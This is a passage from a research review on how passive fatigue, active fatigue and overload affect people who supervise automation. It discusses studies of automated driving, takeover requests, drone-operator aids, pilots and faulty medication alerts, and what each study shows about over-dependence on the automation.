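The passive group differed from the control group on only one of these scales, finding the drive less challenging. They did not report focusing less on the task or avoiding it more. They had lost energy and interest without deciding to give up, which is hard to reconcile with Hockey's idea of disengagement. Saxby and colleagues suggest that gusts keep reminding a driver of the task, whereas someone in an automated car has to keep the goal in mind without such reminders. If they are right, a passively fatigued operator who accepts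 a wrong recommendation may well have intended to check it.

Engagement fell more on longer drives in all three conditions. The control group rated the drive as challenging at first, but by 50 minutes their ratings had dropped to about the passive group's level. Ordinary driving on a quiet road had evidently started to produce something like passive fatigue too, so the control drivers were no longer fresh.

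### An emergency after the drive

In Study 2, Saxby and colleagues tested whether these states affect safety. They had 168 students, 28 per group, drive for 10 or 30 minutes, with stronger and more frequent gusts in the active condition. Everyone then drove for four minutes on the same flat, straight road, without gusts or automation. About two and a half minutes in, a parked van pulled out in front of the car.

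Drivers took an average of 1.16 seconds to brake in the active condition, 1.22 in the control condition and 1.38 in the passive condition. The passive group was reliably slower than both other groups. It also took 1.02 seconds to start steering away, compared with 0.65 in the active group. These averages leave out drivers who never braked or never swerved. The passive group braked 0.16 seconds later than the control group, a difference of about half a standard deviation. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers 4 metres in that time.

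Most drivers in all three conditions hit the van. The passive group avoided it least often, and none of the 28 people who had spent 30 minutes in the automated car avoided it. The difference between conditions was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two drive lengths. Too few drivers avoided the van for the researchers to test the effect of drive length, so the result for those 28 people is, on its own, weak evidence that longer automation is more dangerous.

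The reaction times don't show that fatigue built up either. Saxby and colleagues report that condition affected braking and steering times, but they found no effect of drive length. If fatigue had been accumulating, 30 minutes of automation should have slowed people more than 10 minutes did. Shrinking attentional capacity, as Young and Stanton propose, would explain why 10 minutes was enough. But capacity should recover within about a minute, and these drivers had been steering for two and a half minutes when the van appeared. Some other after-effect of the automated drive seems to have persisted, and the drivers' engagement was still low when they filled in the questionnaire.

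The steering data are harder to explain. Saxby and colleagues measured how much each car wandered within its lane before the van appeared, excluding the first 30 seconds, when the passive group was still getting used to the wheel. The passive group's cars wandered less than the active group's (averages of 0.75 and 0.89). By this common measure of driving performance, the passive group drove best, although it was the slowest to react when the van appeared.

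Saxby and colleagues suggest that steady steering may be a poor sign of alertness, because a driver who makes few small corrections may be less ready to make a large one. The active group may instead have still been overcorrecting after up to half an hour of steering against gusts. This second explanation fits the finding that only the passive and active groups differed reliably. Under either explanation, judging fatigue by lane-keeping alone would have identified the wrong drivers as needing rest.

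In this study, distress, the clearest sign of active fatigue in Study 1, rose about equally in all three conditions, perhaps because drivers answered the questionnaire after the emergency had upset everyone. The active group still reported a higher workload than the passive group. The active condition did not slow reactions compared with normal driving, but Saxby and colleagues caution that this could change over several hours, since real drives last much longer than theirs.

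### Supervising a real car

Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, studied the question on a test track in Stuttgart rather than in a simulator. They compared two levels on the standard industry scale of driving automation. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch it constantly. At level 3 the driver may do other things until the car asks for help. Each of 23 people took three 17-minute drives in a prototype, one at each level and one manual. The car drove 2-kilometre loops, at 50 km/h on the straights and 20 km/h in the curves.

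Participants rated the level 3 ride 14 points lower in workload than manual driving and 11 points lower than level 2. On a nine-point scale, they rated themselves 0.8 points sleepier after the level 3 ride than after manual driving. Recordings of electrical activity at the front of the head (EEG) were consistent with the ratings. Compared with manual driving, level 3 increased alpha waves, which often accompany drowsiness, and reduced theta waves, which tend to increase with mental work. These differences were fairly small. Workload at level 2 did not differ reliably from workload in manual driving.

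The car did the driving at both levels, and the main difference was whether participants believed they had to keep watching. Desmond and Hancock define passive fatigue by how little a person's hands and feet have to do, so their definition would treat the two rides alike. But people who felt responsible for catching failures reported about as much workload as people who were driving. *When Context Dominates* (2026), which used workload ratings, skin conductance and measurements of blood flow in the brain, similarly suggests that passive monitoring may itself demand attention, so a driver with no explicit task isn't necessarily calm and ready.

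*Comparative Prefrontal Multimodal Physiological Signatures Under Active- and Passive-Fatigue-Inducing Simulated Driving Paradigms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared active and passive fatigue in the same eleven men. Each man made two 80-minute simulated drives at least a day apart, one on complicated roads that demanded constant decisions and the other on a monotonous highway, using cruise control whenever possible. The men rated their fatigue every 10 minutes, and the researchers used eyelid closures and yawns on video to work out when it changed.

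Zhang and colleagues then calculated a ratio of faster to slower brain waves that is meant to rise with engagement. On the demanding drive, it rose from 0.973 to 1.157 as the men went from no fatigue to moderate fatigue. On the dull drive, it changed mainly at the next stage, falling from 0.806 to 0.761 between moderate and severe fatigue. The two conditions therefore seem to differ in more than how much they tire people. However, a ratio that rises on difficult roads may reflect the effort of driving on them, and the same doubt applies to Saxby's wind gusts. The sample was also very small and included only young men.

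### Automation after a short night

Sleep loss and monotony can both make a driver look drowsy. Vogelpohl, Vollrath and Kühn (2017) separated their effects by varying both in *Übergabe von hochautomatisiertem Fahren zu manueller Steuerung*. They divided 60 drivers aged 18 to 87 into four groups. Half the drivers had slept for just under five hours on average and drove in the evening, in simulated darkness. The other half had slept for nearly eight hours and drove during the day. Within each half, some drove manually and others used level 3 automation. The researchers told those using automation that they didn't have to monitor the car all the time, but gave them nothing else to do.

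Every five minutes, trained observers spent a minute counting signs of fatigue on video, such as yawns and long eyelid closures, and converted them to a score from 0 (awake) to 8 (very strong fatigue). Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, give these average scores for the same experiment:

| Group | Start | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 35 minutes | 55 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
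| Automated, short sleep | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | – | – |
| Automated, normal sleep | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Manual, short sleep | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | – |
| Manual, normal sleep | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The dashes mark times when at least half of a group had finished. The researchers ended a short-sleep drive once the driver reached a score of 3, but never before 15 minutes. Later averages for those groups leave out the sleepiest people, so the 15-minute column gives the fairest comparison. At that point, automation had added 0.9 points to the score of people who had slept normally and 1.9 points to the score of those who had not. Well-rested people in an automated car already looked slightly more fatigued than short sleepers who were driving.

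The drivers' own ratings help show that the well-rested drivers and the short sleepers had different kinds of fatigue. Just after the experiment, Vogelpohl and colleagues asked people how sleepy they had been before the end of the drive and how sleepy they were now. Well-rested drivers rated their earlier sleepiness at 6.9 out of 9 if they had used automation and 4.6 if they had driven manually, but after the drive the two groups felt about equally awake. The short sleepers stayed sleepy whether they had driven manually or used automation. Stopping the task therefore relieved the fatigue it had caused but not the fatigue caused by lack of sleep, which is roughly what we would expect from the definitions of fatigue and sleepiness.

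At the end of each automated drive, heavy rain set in and the car asked the driver to take over. About five seconds later, the vehicle ahead braked hard, but nobody crashed. After about an hour in the automated car, well-rested drivers took an average of 2.5 seconds to switch off the automation. In an earlier experiment by the same team, drivers took 2.6 seconds after only about five minutes. Drivers had become visibly fatigued over half an hour, but the speed of this simple response had hardly changed.

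The short sleepers took 3.6 seconds on average, which was not a statistically significant difference from the well-rested group. But four of them took roughly five to eight seconds. All four had very long eyelid closures in the minute before the request, and two had briefly nodded off. Their eyes were open when the request came, so a quick look at their faces would have suggested they were ready to drive.

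Drivers also need to work out what is happening on the road. Drivers using automation first glanced at the speedometer after 6.3 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds for manual drivers who heard a warning at the same moment. The delay was similar after a short night's sleep and after a long drive, so Vogelpohl and colleagues attribute it to automation in general rather than to either source of fatigue.

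### Do tired drivers take over badly?

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that long automated drives make people tired. In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue* (Coyne, Khan and colleagues, 2026), people reported more fatigue after 50 minutes of automated driving than after a baseline period of manual driving. Four in five showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Participants' heart rates also fell, and they blinked more. They were less fatigued when they did an N-back memory task in the automated car, which suggests that having nothing to do contributes more to fatigue than automation itself.

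The effect on takeovers is much less consistent. In *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), a quarter of the people in a condition designed to encourage fatigue showed strong signs of it or fell asleep, mostly after 20 to 40 minutes. Yet after an hour they took over no worse than people in a condition designed to keep them alert. In *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving*, Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler (2019) had drivers do other tasks while the car drove, then take over after 50 minutes. Drivers whose task had been monotonous monitoring performed worse in the takeover.

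Results also differ on which part of driving suffers. Saxby's passive group reacted slowly but steered steadily. *Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that fatigue mainly degraded drivers' control of the car and had less effect on how soon they responded.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the emergencies. Saxby's van came without warning, whereas a takeover request is a loud signal with an exact instruction for the driver. A drowsy person can respond quickly to an alarm and still be slow to spot a hazard. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* adds some evidence about detection, which began to worsen after 40 minutes of automated driving.

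Some people also tire sooner than others, so a group's average can hide both alert drivers and sleeping ones. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) allows for this by treating 20 monotonous minutes of automated driving as likely to produce passive fatigue, without assuming that it affects everyone equally.

### Pilots

Pilots spend much of a cruise supervising an autopilot, but researchers have rarely studied passive fatigue in the cockpit. In one experiment, 26 well-rested, licensed pilots worked for an hour on a computer version of some cockpit tasks, such as monitoring a system for warnings. The researchers compared a scenario with very little to do against one with a moderate workload. As with drivers, the pilots who had little to do reacted more slowly.

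The pilots' questionnaire answers contradict the driving results. Task engagement rose more in the monotonous scenario than in the moderate one, so a researcher who relied on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that the monotonous hour had been good for the pilots. The monotony may have made them worse at judging their own state. If so, loss of engagement is a less dependable sign of passive fatigue than Saxby's results suggest. Or something other than passive fatigue may have caused the slow reactions. The sample was too small to show which explanation is right.

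Fatigue can also carry over from one task to the next. *Fatigue in pilots who commute by driving* (Kontotasios, 2020) surveyed 419 professional pilots and concluded that long, mentally demanding drives to the airport put many of them at greater risk of accidents in the air and on the way home. Kontotasios then tested 60 non-pilots to see whether the kind of fatigue mattered. One group drove manually for an hour, a second supervised a level 2 car for an hour, and a control group did neither. All three then did 32 minutes of simulated flying tasks that required no pilot training, followed by a 14-minute manual drive.

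In Kontotasios's experiment, a long drive increased fatigue in the later tasks, especially when it had caused active fatigue. Saxby found that the passive condition did more harm, but tested people a few minutes after their drive, on a road that was still quiet. Kontotasios gave drivers new and busier work for three-quarters of an hour. Passive fatigue may fade once people have something to do, as it apparently did when Vogelpohl's well-rested drivers finished, while active fatigue may take longer to recover from. An hour of manual driving may also have been long enough to cause the active fatigue that Saxby's gusts largely failed to produce.

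If researchers tire people with a dull watch and then give them a new task with an automated aid, the switch may wake them up before the measurement starts. To measure how passive fatigue affects dependence on the aid, researchers need to have the aid make its mistakes during the watch.

### Why slow reactions do not prove over-dependence

A late reaction to a van is weak evidence of whether a driver trusted the car too much. The automation was already off when Saxby's emergency occurred, so drivers could not have been depending on it then. During the automated drive itself, the failure signal never appeared, so the records would not distinguish drivers who watched the diamonds from those who ignored them.

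Takeover requests have a different limitation as a test of over-dependence. A car issues one only when it has detected a problem, whereas an over-dependent operator misses mistakes that the automation does not announce. The failures in the 1998 experiment are closer to this, because the automation steered the car the wrong way. But the researchers measured how well people steered afterwards, not how closely they had been watching beforehand. None of these experiments gave people a series of good and bad recommendations, so they provide no acceptance rates or commission error rates to compare.

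Slow reactions could accompany either more or less dependence on automation, since a tired person may accept an aid's advice unchecked or ignore it. The driving results make it more plausible that a tired person would fail to notice problems, but they don't show whether dependence would rise or fall.

Using automation to cause passive fatigue is also circular. The passive group depends on the automation completely because the experimenter has told them to let it drive, so their dependence is part of the treatment and can't also serve as the outcome. Comparing them with manual drivers mixes the effects of fatigue with the effects of not having controlled the car. Letting people choose whether to use the automation would not solve this, because *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* reports that drivers who are already tired are more likely to turn it on.

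A better test would give every participant the same aid throughout the session and vary only the workload. If the aid made wrong recommendations both early and late, researchers could separate the immediate effect of workload from the effect of fatigue, which should grow with time.

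## Overload experiments with automated aids

In overload experiments, unlike the driving experiments, researchers give people an aid that makes mistakes, give them other work to do at the same time, and record how many of the aid's mistakes they miss. Most of these experiments last an hour or less, so they show how people behave while overloaded, which may differ from how they behave once the overload has tired them.

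### Complacency and competing tasks

The classic evidence that busy people depend too much on automation is the flight-simulation experiment behind the attentional account. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in four 30-minute sessions. Software monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions, but people had to catch the ones it missed. After about 20 minutes, people who also had to manage tracking and fuel caught far fewer of these if the software's reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. People without those added tasks did not become complacent.

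*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the part of this work that combined the three tasks. The 24 participants faced 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block. The software caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. For the rest, it alternated between these rates from block to block. When the software missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had 10 seconds to press a key.

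The researchers measured dependence by the share of the software's failures that participants detected. Participants whose software alternated in reliability detected more than 80% after the fourth block, while detection stayed low among those whose software had constant reliability. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similarly high rates when they monitored by hand. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut the software down completely. The constant-reliability group then improved but still detected a smaller share than the alternating-reliability group.

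Some of these misses may have come from a sensible division of attention. The more reliable software failed twice in a 10-minute block, for 10 seconds each time, so participants had something to catch during only 20 of the 600 seconds. To be sure of catching both failures, they would have had to check the gauges at least every 10 seconds while also steering. The researchers had also told them to focus on tracking and fuel, while warning that the software was not completely reliable. Neglecting the gauges is harder to defend when the software misses 7 of 16 malfunctions, yet participants with that software did no better, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

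Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for the misses. Participants whose software alternated in reliability did the same manual work for the same length of time, so fatigue should have made them miss failures too. Instead, their advantage grew across the blocks. It seems more likely that participants with consistent software learned what to expect from it and stopped looking. The manual work gave both groups a reason to look elsewhere, but participants with unpredictable software did not become complacent.

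The 1993 study also compared having other tasks with having none, so it does not show that dependence keeps rising as a busy person gets busier.

### More work for the drone operator

In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) tested whether overloaded operators save effort by depending more on a fairly reliable aid. They expected this result, which Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional theory implies, but overloaded operators tended to depend on the aid less. Lin's doctoral dissertation, *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (2017), describes the experiment in more detail.

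After about an hour of training, 101 students each managed four simulated drones for 60 minutes. Two surveillance tasks had an automated aid that was right 80% of the time. In the image task, the operator had 30 seconds to count the diamonds among 19 to 26 green symbols and choose from eight answers, one of which the aid highlighted. In the tank task, the aid recommended for or against authorising a weapon, and the operator had 20 seconds to decide. Hostile and allied tanks differed slightly in body width and barrel length, and Lin had degraded the pictures to make the tanks harder to tell apart.

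Lin kept the number of surveillance images constant and varied the amount of other work, such as answering radio calls, clicking on warning lights, comparing pairs of digits and looking up information. These other events add up to 102 in the low-demand hour and 820 in the high-demand hour, though Lin also gives overall rates of 6 and 14 tasks a minute, which imply a smaller contrast. Lin also compared two levels of automation. Under management by consent, the aid acted only after the operator accepted or changed its recommendation. Under management by exception, it acted on its own recommendation unless the operator chose something else before time ran out.

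The main measure of dependence was the acceptance rate. Lin counted the images that operators never opened separately, as neglect.

| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rated workload (0–100) | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| Distress, before and after | 8.1 → 6.9 | 9.2 → 10.8 |
| Task engagement, before and after | 21.8 → 20.3 | 21.3 → 22.2 |
| Accuracy, both tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Tank images never opened | about 6 | 12 |
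| Acceptance rate, image task | about 75.7% | about 75.5% |
| Acceptance rate, tank task | 75.4% | 70.5% |

The image-task rates and the low-demand figure for unopened tank images are calculated from Lin's other averages. Extra work hardly changed dependence in the image task, but it lowered the acceptance rate in the tank task by 4.9 percentage points, about 0.6 standard deviations. Operators under management by exception followed the aid slightly more often than those under management by consent (75.6% versus 72.8%), although they did not find the workload lighter.

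Lin and colleagues present the fall in dependence as unexpected, but Lin's dissertation had predicted that operators with less to do would rely on the aid more, noting that low demand may make people lose engagement. The experiment had no condition with an ordinary workload, so the busy operators may have depended on the aid less than usual, or the underoccupied ones may have depended on it more.

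### Which recommendations did busy operators reject?

Lin doesn't report responses to right and wrong recommendations separately, but the tank task had only two answers, so we can estimate them with the formulas from the illustration of sixty decisions. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − r) × (2b − 1),

where r is the aid's reliability and b is the share of its wrong recommendations that people accepted. Across all participants, the acceptance rate in the tank task was 72.9% and accuracy was 75.7%. With r at 80%, b works out at 43%, and the share of right recommendations accepted (a) at about 80%.

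A student who accepted all of the aid's advice would have been right 80% of the time. The students averaged 75.7%, so using their own judgement lowered their accuracy overall. They were over-dependent on some trials, accepting more than two-fifths of the aid's mistakes, but they made more errors by rejecting a fifth of its good advice.

Under high demand, accuracy in the tank task fell by about half a standard deviation, or roughly 5 points, and the acceptance rate fell by nearly as much. The difference between them therefore barely changed, and b stayed at about 43%. The share of good recommendations that operators accepted fell from about 84% to 77%. On this estimate, overload increased under-dependence but left the rate of commission errors about the same.

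The estimate is rough. Each point of error in the accuracy figures moves b by 2.5 points, so overload could have raised commission errors slightly. Time-outs also affect the percentages. Still, the result is far from the clear rise in mistakes let through by operators that the attentional theory predicts.

Time-outs could also explain part of the fall in the acceptance rate. Under management by consent, Lin divided the number of accepted recommendations by all images, including those that timed out, so an unopened image counted as a failure to follow the aid. In a hypothetical hour with 60 tank images, leaving six more unopened would lower the rate by about 8 points, even if the operator treated the remaining images as before.

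This could not happen under management by exception, however, because the aid went ahead on its own when time ran out. If time-outs fully explained the fall in dependence, it should have been steep under management by consent and very small under management by exception. Lin reports that the effect of demand differed between the image task and the tank task, but reports no such difference between the two levels of automation. Time-outs may therefore have exaggerated the fall without causing all of it.

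### Taking charge, running out of time or losing trust

Lin and colleagues suggest that some operators respond to overload by taking charge themselves. Their evidence is that people high in conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and dependable, were especially likely to override the aid when demand was high. In the tank task, conscientiousness correlated with the acceptance rate at −.37 under high demand and .06 under low demand. Under high demand, someone one standard deviation more conscientious than average followed about 3 percentage points fewer recommendations.

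These conscientious operators also left fewer tank images unopened. Unopened images can only lower the acceptance rate or leave it unchanged, so the way Lin counted time-outs cannot explain why they had lower rates. They appear to have looked at more images and disagreed with the aid more often. They also reported more engagement after the demanding hour (a correlation of .43), which fits the idea that they were making an effort to do the job themselves.

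Under high demand, this effort did not make conscientious operators more accurate in the tank task. If anything, they were slightly less accurate, though the correlation of −.21 was not statistically significant. Extraverted and agreeable people also followed the aid less when they were busy, with correlations of about −.34, but it is not obvious that these traits would make people want to take charge. Lin tested five personality traits against several measures of performance, so some of these associations may be due to chance. A personality score is also only indirect evidence of why someone overrode a recommendation.

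A more ordinary explanation is that operators, faced with more than ten other events a minute, may not have had time to consider what the aid recommended. The number of unopened tank images doubled, which shows that time was short. But once an image was open, reading the recommendation took little time, because the aid in the image task just highlighted an answer. If operators had been too rushed to use the aid, dependence might have fallen in the image task as well, unless that task's extra 10 seconds made the difference.

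The aid evidently still had some influence on busy operators, unless they and the aid tended to be wrong about the same images. The operators agreed with the aid on 70.5% of images, whereas a person who judges tanks without help and is right about 73% of the time would agree with an 80% reliable aid on about 64%, if their errors were unrelated to the aid's.

Hurrying may instead have made their own inspection worse. An operator who glances at a blurred tank and misjudges it will override good advice, believing the aid is wrong. Resource theory allows for this, because poor checking leads operators both to reject good advice and to accept bad advice. But poorer checking alone should also have let more of the aid's mistakes through. Poorer checking together with less willingness to defer to the aid would explain why operators rejected more good recommendations while commission errors stayed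 about the same. The acceptance rate and accuracy figures cannot show how much each contributed.

Ratings of trust after the hour did not differ between the two levels of demand. They were also almost unrelated to behaviour, with a correlation of .09 between trust in the tank aid and how often people followed it. People who trusted the aid as much as anyone else still overrode it. A single rating at the end could miss brief losses of trust after an obvious mistake, but these results don't support the idea that overload made people distrustful.

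Skill seems to have mattered more than trust. People with more experience of action video games were more accurate in the tank task and also followed the aid more. This makes sense if many overrides were errors rather than signs of competence.

### Prescribing with a faulty alert system

The experiments on electronic prescribing use a better measure of over-dependence, because they compare the errors people make with a faulty aid to those they make with no aid. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students nine scenarios, each with an invented patient and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, an alert correctly identified the dangerous medicine. In others, the system missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe one. The rest had no alerts.

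The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could check any medicine in a drug reference. Prescribing the dangerous medicine was an omission error, and leaving out the safe medicine because of the false alarm was a commission error.

Lyell and colleagues varied the load by changing the scenarios' complexity and adding interruptions. Simple scenarios had three medicines, and complex ones had eight, with more symptoms, test results and allergies to compare with them. In a third version, the system interrupted a simple scenario while the student was reading about a drug. The student had to calculate a dose, which required holding three pieces of information in mind.

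| Scenario | Missed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine: faulty alerts | Left out the safe medicine: no alerts | Left out the safe medicine: faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Students depended heavily on the alerts. In the simple scenarios, more than two-thirds obeyed the false alarm and left out a safe medicine, although almost nobody left out the same kind of medicine without an alarm. The false alarm raised commission errors by 66 percentage points in simple scenarios and 52 in complex ones. This difference was not reliable, but it runs slightly counter to the view that overload increases dependence.

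Load may still have affected checking. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses how long the same students spent in the drug reference, leaving out the interrupted scenarios. Among those who opened it, the share of time spent reading fell from 33.6% in simple scenarios to 19.5% in complex ones. This looks like the complacency the theories predict.

But complex scenarios took longer, a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds compared with 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple ones. Multiplying these times by the shares gives roughly 63 seconds of reading in a complex scenario and 55 in a simple one, though this is only approximate because it mixes medians with averages. Students spent about the same total time checking but had to spread it over eight medicines instead of three, so the time per medicine fell from about 18 seconds to about 8.

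The students seem to have chosen well which medicines to check. They were about as likely in complex scenarios as in simple ones to open the entry for the dangerous medicine or for the medicine in the false alarm, which may be why their errors did not increase. Students who did not open the relevant entry made more errors, but opening it did not always prevent them. In the faulty-alert scenarios, 46% of students still missed the dangerous medicine after opening the entry that would have identified it, so click records alone would overstate how carefully students checked.

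*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* summarises a further analysis of the same experiment, which examined whether high mental load caused the students to depend on the alerts. Students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced less load than those who caught it, most likely because checking takes effort and people who leave it to the alerts avoid that effort. Researchers who only correlate workload with errors could therefore conclude that low workload causes over-dependence, when over-dependence actually lowers workload.

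Each period of overload was short. Students did simple and complex scenarios in random order, so a demanding one could come after a few minutes of easier work. The experiment provides good evidence about short bursts of extra load, but little evidence about what the same students would do at the end of a night shift on the wards.

### When pilots choose their own help

Overloaded people can also reduce their work by switching automation on. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied this with 17 US Army aviators, who tracked a target, managed resources, monitored a system and answered radio messages at the same time. The aviators could hand any of the four tasks to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance dipped.

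The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each, with two-minute rests between them. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Task difficulty changed within each trial, in the order 3-9-6-9-3 or 9-3-9-6-9. Ranes and colleagues measured dependence as the share of time the automation was on, and separately recorded whether the aviator had switched it on unprompted or in response to a prompt.

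Neither the order of difficulty nor the reliability of the automation affected how much the aviators used it. This is a weak test of overload, because both kinds of trial contained easy and hard stretches. If the stretches were equally long, the average difficulty was 6 in one order and 7.2 in the other. Comparing whole trials could easily hide an effect of load within a trial, especially with only 17 people. The absence of a reliability effect is more worrying, since it suggests that the aviators did not adjust their use to how well the automation worked, although five minutes may not have been long enough for them to learn this.

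The kind of task mattered much more. The aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but radio messages in only 25 and monitoring in 24. They mostly automated the tasks that needed continuous attention. Greater use of the automation was associated with better performance, so their choices look more like sensible delegation than over-dependence.

Ranes and colleagues did find one link with load. Aviators' workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. We would expect this if overload made people readier to accept help. However, prompts appeared only when performance had dipped, so the aviators who were struggling most may have had the best reason to accept. The result also concerns handing over a whole task, whereas Lin's operators had to judge one recommendation at a time. A busy person could plausibly pass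 the tracking to the autopilot while disputing automated advice about targets.

As in Lin's experiment, trust ratings did not predict behaviour. Aviators who trusted the automation more did not leave it on longer, switch it on more often or accept more prompts.

### Harder questions for an AI system

Studies of AI advice often make the decision itself harder instead of adding other work. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments that linked harder tasks to stronger over-reliance, which seems to contradict Lin's result. The results may differ because the tasks were demanding for different reasons. When a question is too hard for a person, her own judgement becomes less accurate and she has good reason to defer to the system, whereas a person interrupted by radio calls may still believe that she can identify a tank herself.

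Suppose someone is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and has an adviser who is right 80% of the time on both. She does best to trust herself on easy questions and follow the adviser on hard ones. Her acceptance rate should therefore rise with difficulty, even if she is not tired and is using the advice well.

Figliè and colleagues had 134 industrial decision-makers use either a chatbot built on a large language model or an ordinary dashboard of charts to answer questions about a factory. Each person completed three tasks of increasing complexity. The chatbot made the work feel less demanding overall and made the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool was consistently more accurate.

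Figliè and colleagues measured intended reliance, or how willing people said they were to base later decisions on the tool. Participants did not prefer the chatbot as a sole basis for those decisions, which suggests that making a task feel easier is not enough to make people want to depend on an AI system. But participants did not accept or reject a series of AI recommendations, so we can't tell how many mistakes they would have let through. Their stated intentions may not predict this, since trust ratings were weakly related to behaviour in the drone and aviation experiments.

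### Brief overload and active fatigue

An experimenter who measures dependence only while people are overloaded can't separate active fatigue from momentary workload, however heavy the load.

Of these experiments, Lin's comes closest to producing active fatigue, because high demand lasted an hour and raised distress. But distress rose by only about 0.3 standard deviations, and engagement rose slightly instead of falling. The overloaded students seem to have been stressed and fairly absorbed, much like Saxby's drivers in the wind gusts. If any students were becoming fatigued, it may have been those with little to do, whose engagement fell.

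Differences between people in the high-demand group also suggest that active fatigue did not drive the fall in dependence. Distress and engagement after the hour were barely correlated with how often people followed the aid in the tank task (−.09 and −.01). If active fatigue had caused the fall, we would expect the most distressed operators to show it most clearly. Those operators were instead less accurate and left more images unopened.

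Lin's acceptance rates are averages over the whole hour, so they could hide a change over time, such as an operator who overrode the aid at first and accepted everything by the end. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, treated time on task as a variable in a multi-drone simulation with 131 participants, but that experiment is more informative about monotony than overload.

Hockey's model gives a reason to expect a change, because the ill effects of extra effort can appear later, as they did for the most motivated people in Earle's spacecraft simulation. The same may be true of the conscientious drone operators. After insisting on making their own decisions for an hour, they could be the most likely to accept recommendations without checking them in the next hour.

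Researchers could test this by giving one group several hours of heavy work and another several hours of moderate work, then giving both the same moderately busy task with the same fallible aid. Current workload could not explain any difference between the groups on this final task, because it would be the same for both. If the overloaded group accepted more wrong recommendations than the other group on the final task, but not during the overload itself, then Lin's result and the theory that fatigue increases dependence could both be right.

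## Monotony experiments with automated aids

To learn how passive fatigue affects dependence, researchers have to give people an aid and very little to do for long enough to tire them. The most direct evidence comes from a two-hour drone simulation with 131 students. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues reported how the aid's reliability affected the results in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016). Their fuller 2019 article added the changes in vigilance and the differences between students. Both describe the same experiment, so they are not independent evidence.

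### Two quiet hours with four drones

Wohleber and colleagues used the same simulation as Lin's overload experiment but gave students far less to do. Each student supervised four drones for 120 minutes while the software planned every route. The students received 120 surveillance images and about 100 smaller events, such as an unidentified aircraft to click on or a warning light to acknowledge. This was about two events a minute, whereas Lin put the rate for busy students at 14 a minute.

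Half the images belonged to the symbol-counting task Lin used and half to the tank task, with the same time limits. Each tank picture showed two to seven similar-looking tanks. The aid drew red squares around those it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike. The student then confirmed the recommendation or chose the alternative. In both tasks the aid acted only with the student's consent, so an image the student ignored timed out.

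The aid was right 86.7% of the time for 67 students and 60% for the other 64. Each task had 60 images, so the better aid made about 8 mistakes per task and the worse one made 24. The researchers wanted values on either side of 70% because Wickens and Dixon had reviewed 20 studies and found that aids below roughly that level were worse than no aid. Each student had trained for about an hour with the version of the aid used in their task, so they had some idea of how accurate it was.

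The two hours produced a fairly clear case of passive fatigue. Task engagement fell by about 1.3 standard deviations (d = 1.31), while distress did not change reliably. Rated workload averaged about 36 out of 100, compared with 46 for the less busy students in Lin's experiment. Matthews reports in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations* that eye-tracking also showed signs of fatigue in a two-hour monotonous run of this simulation. But the students filled in the first questionnaire before their training, so the fall in engagement covers about three hours of work, and some may have been tired when the mission began.

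The worse aid also made the job harder. Students with the worse aid rated their workload at 39.7, against 32.3 for those with the better one. They were also the only ones who became more worried. The images and the other events were the same, so the extra work presumably came from dealing with an aid that was so often wrong.

### A fall in dependence

Wohleber and colleagues expected dependence to grow during the session. If tired people try to save effort, as Hockey's theory suggests, they should confirm more of the aid's recommendations over time. In the tank task, dependence fell instead. Students at first accepted more recommendations than the aid's reliability warranted, and by the end they accepted fewer. The decline was larger and more erratic with the 60% aid than with the 86.7% aid. Dependence showed no clear trend in the symbol-counting task.

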